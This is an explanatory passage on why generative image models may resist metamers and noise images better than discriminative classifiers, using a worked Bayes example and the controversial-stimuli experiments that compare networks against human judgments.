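A made-up example shows why. Every image in it shows either a bear or a clock, and the two are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image shows a bear is the probability of the image given a bear, divided by the sum of its probabilities given a bear and given a clock.

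| Image | Probability if the subject is a bear | Probability if the subject is a clock | Probability that it shows a bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a bear | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% |
| Noise | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ | 99.9% |

A discriminative network outputs only the last column, so the noise and the photograph are metamers at its final stage. It classifies both as "bear" with high confidence, because the noise is a thousand times more probable for a bear than for a clock. A generative model also has the middle columns, where the noise is a million times less probable than the photograph. A metamer of the generative model would have to match those numbers too, so the noise does not qualify.

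The advantage depends on the model estimating these probabilities well. If it wrongly gave some kinds of noise the same probabilities as a photograph of a bear, that noise would again be a metamer of the photograph.

Some evidence for generative models comes from experiments that test networks on images they classify differently. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte introduced the method in *Controversial stimuli* (2019; journal version 2020). They synthesize an image that one network classifies as, for example, a 3 and another as a 7, and ask people what they see. People can't agree with both networks, so every answer counts against at least one. The experimenter doesn't need to know the correct answer beforehand, so the images can be very unlike any photograph.

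Metamers from the transfer experiments can serve the same purpose. If the generating network labels an image "bear" and another network labels it "clock", the image is controversial between them. If people answer "clock", that counts against the generating network, and if they answer "bird", that counts against both. Unlike a metamer, a controversial image only has to make the networks' final answers differ, so it can't show which stage is responsible.

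Feather and colleagues cite *Controversial stimuli* as an indication that training a network partly as a generative model can bring it closer to human perception. That evidence comes from small-scale tasks, and when they wrote in 2023, nobody knew how to build generative models that recognized things as well as people do across many categories. A direct test would be to train the same architecture with and without a generative objective, make metamers from both versions, and compare how often people recognize them.
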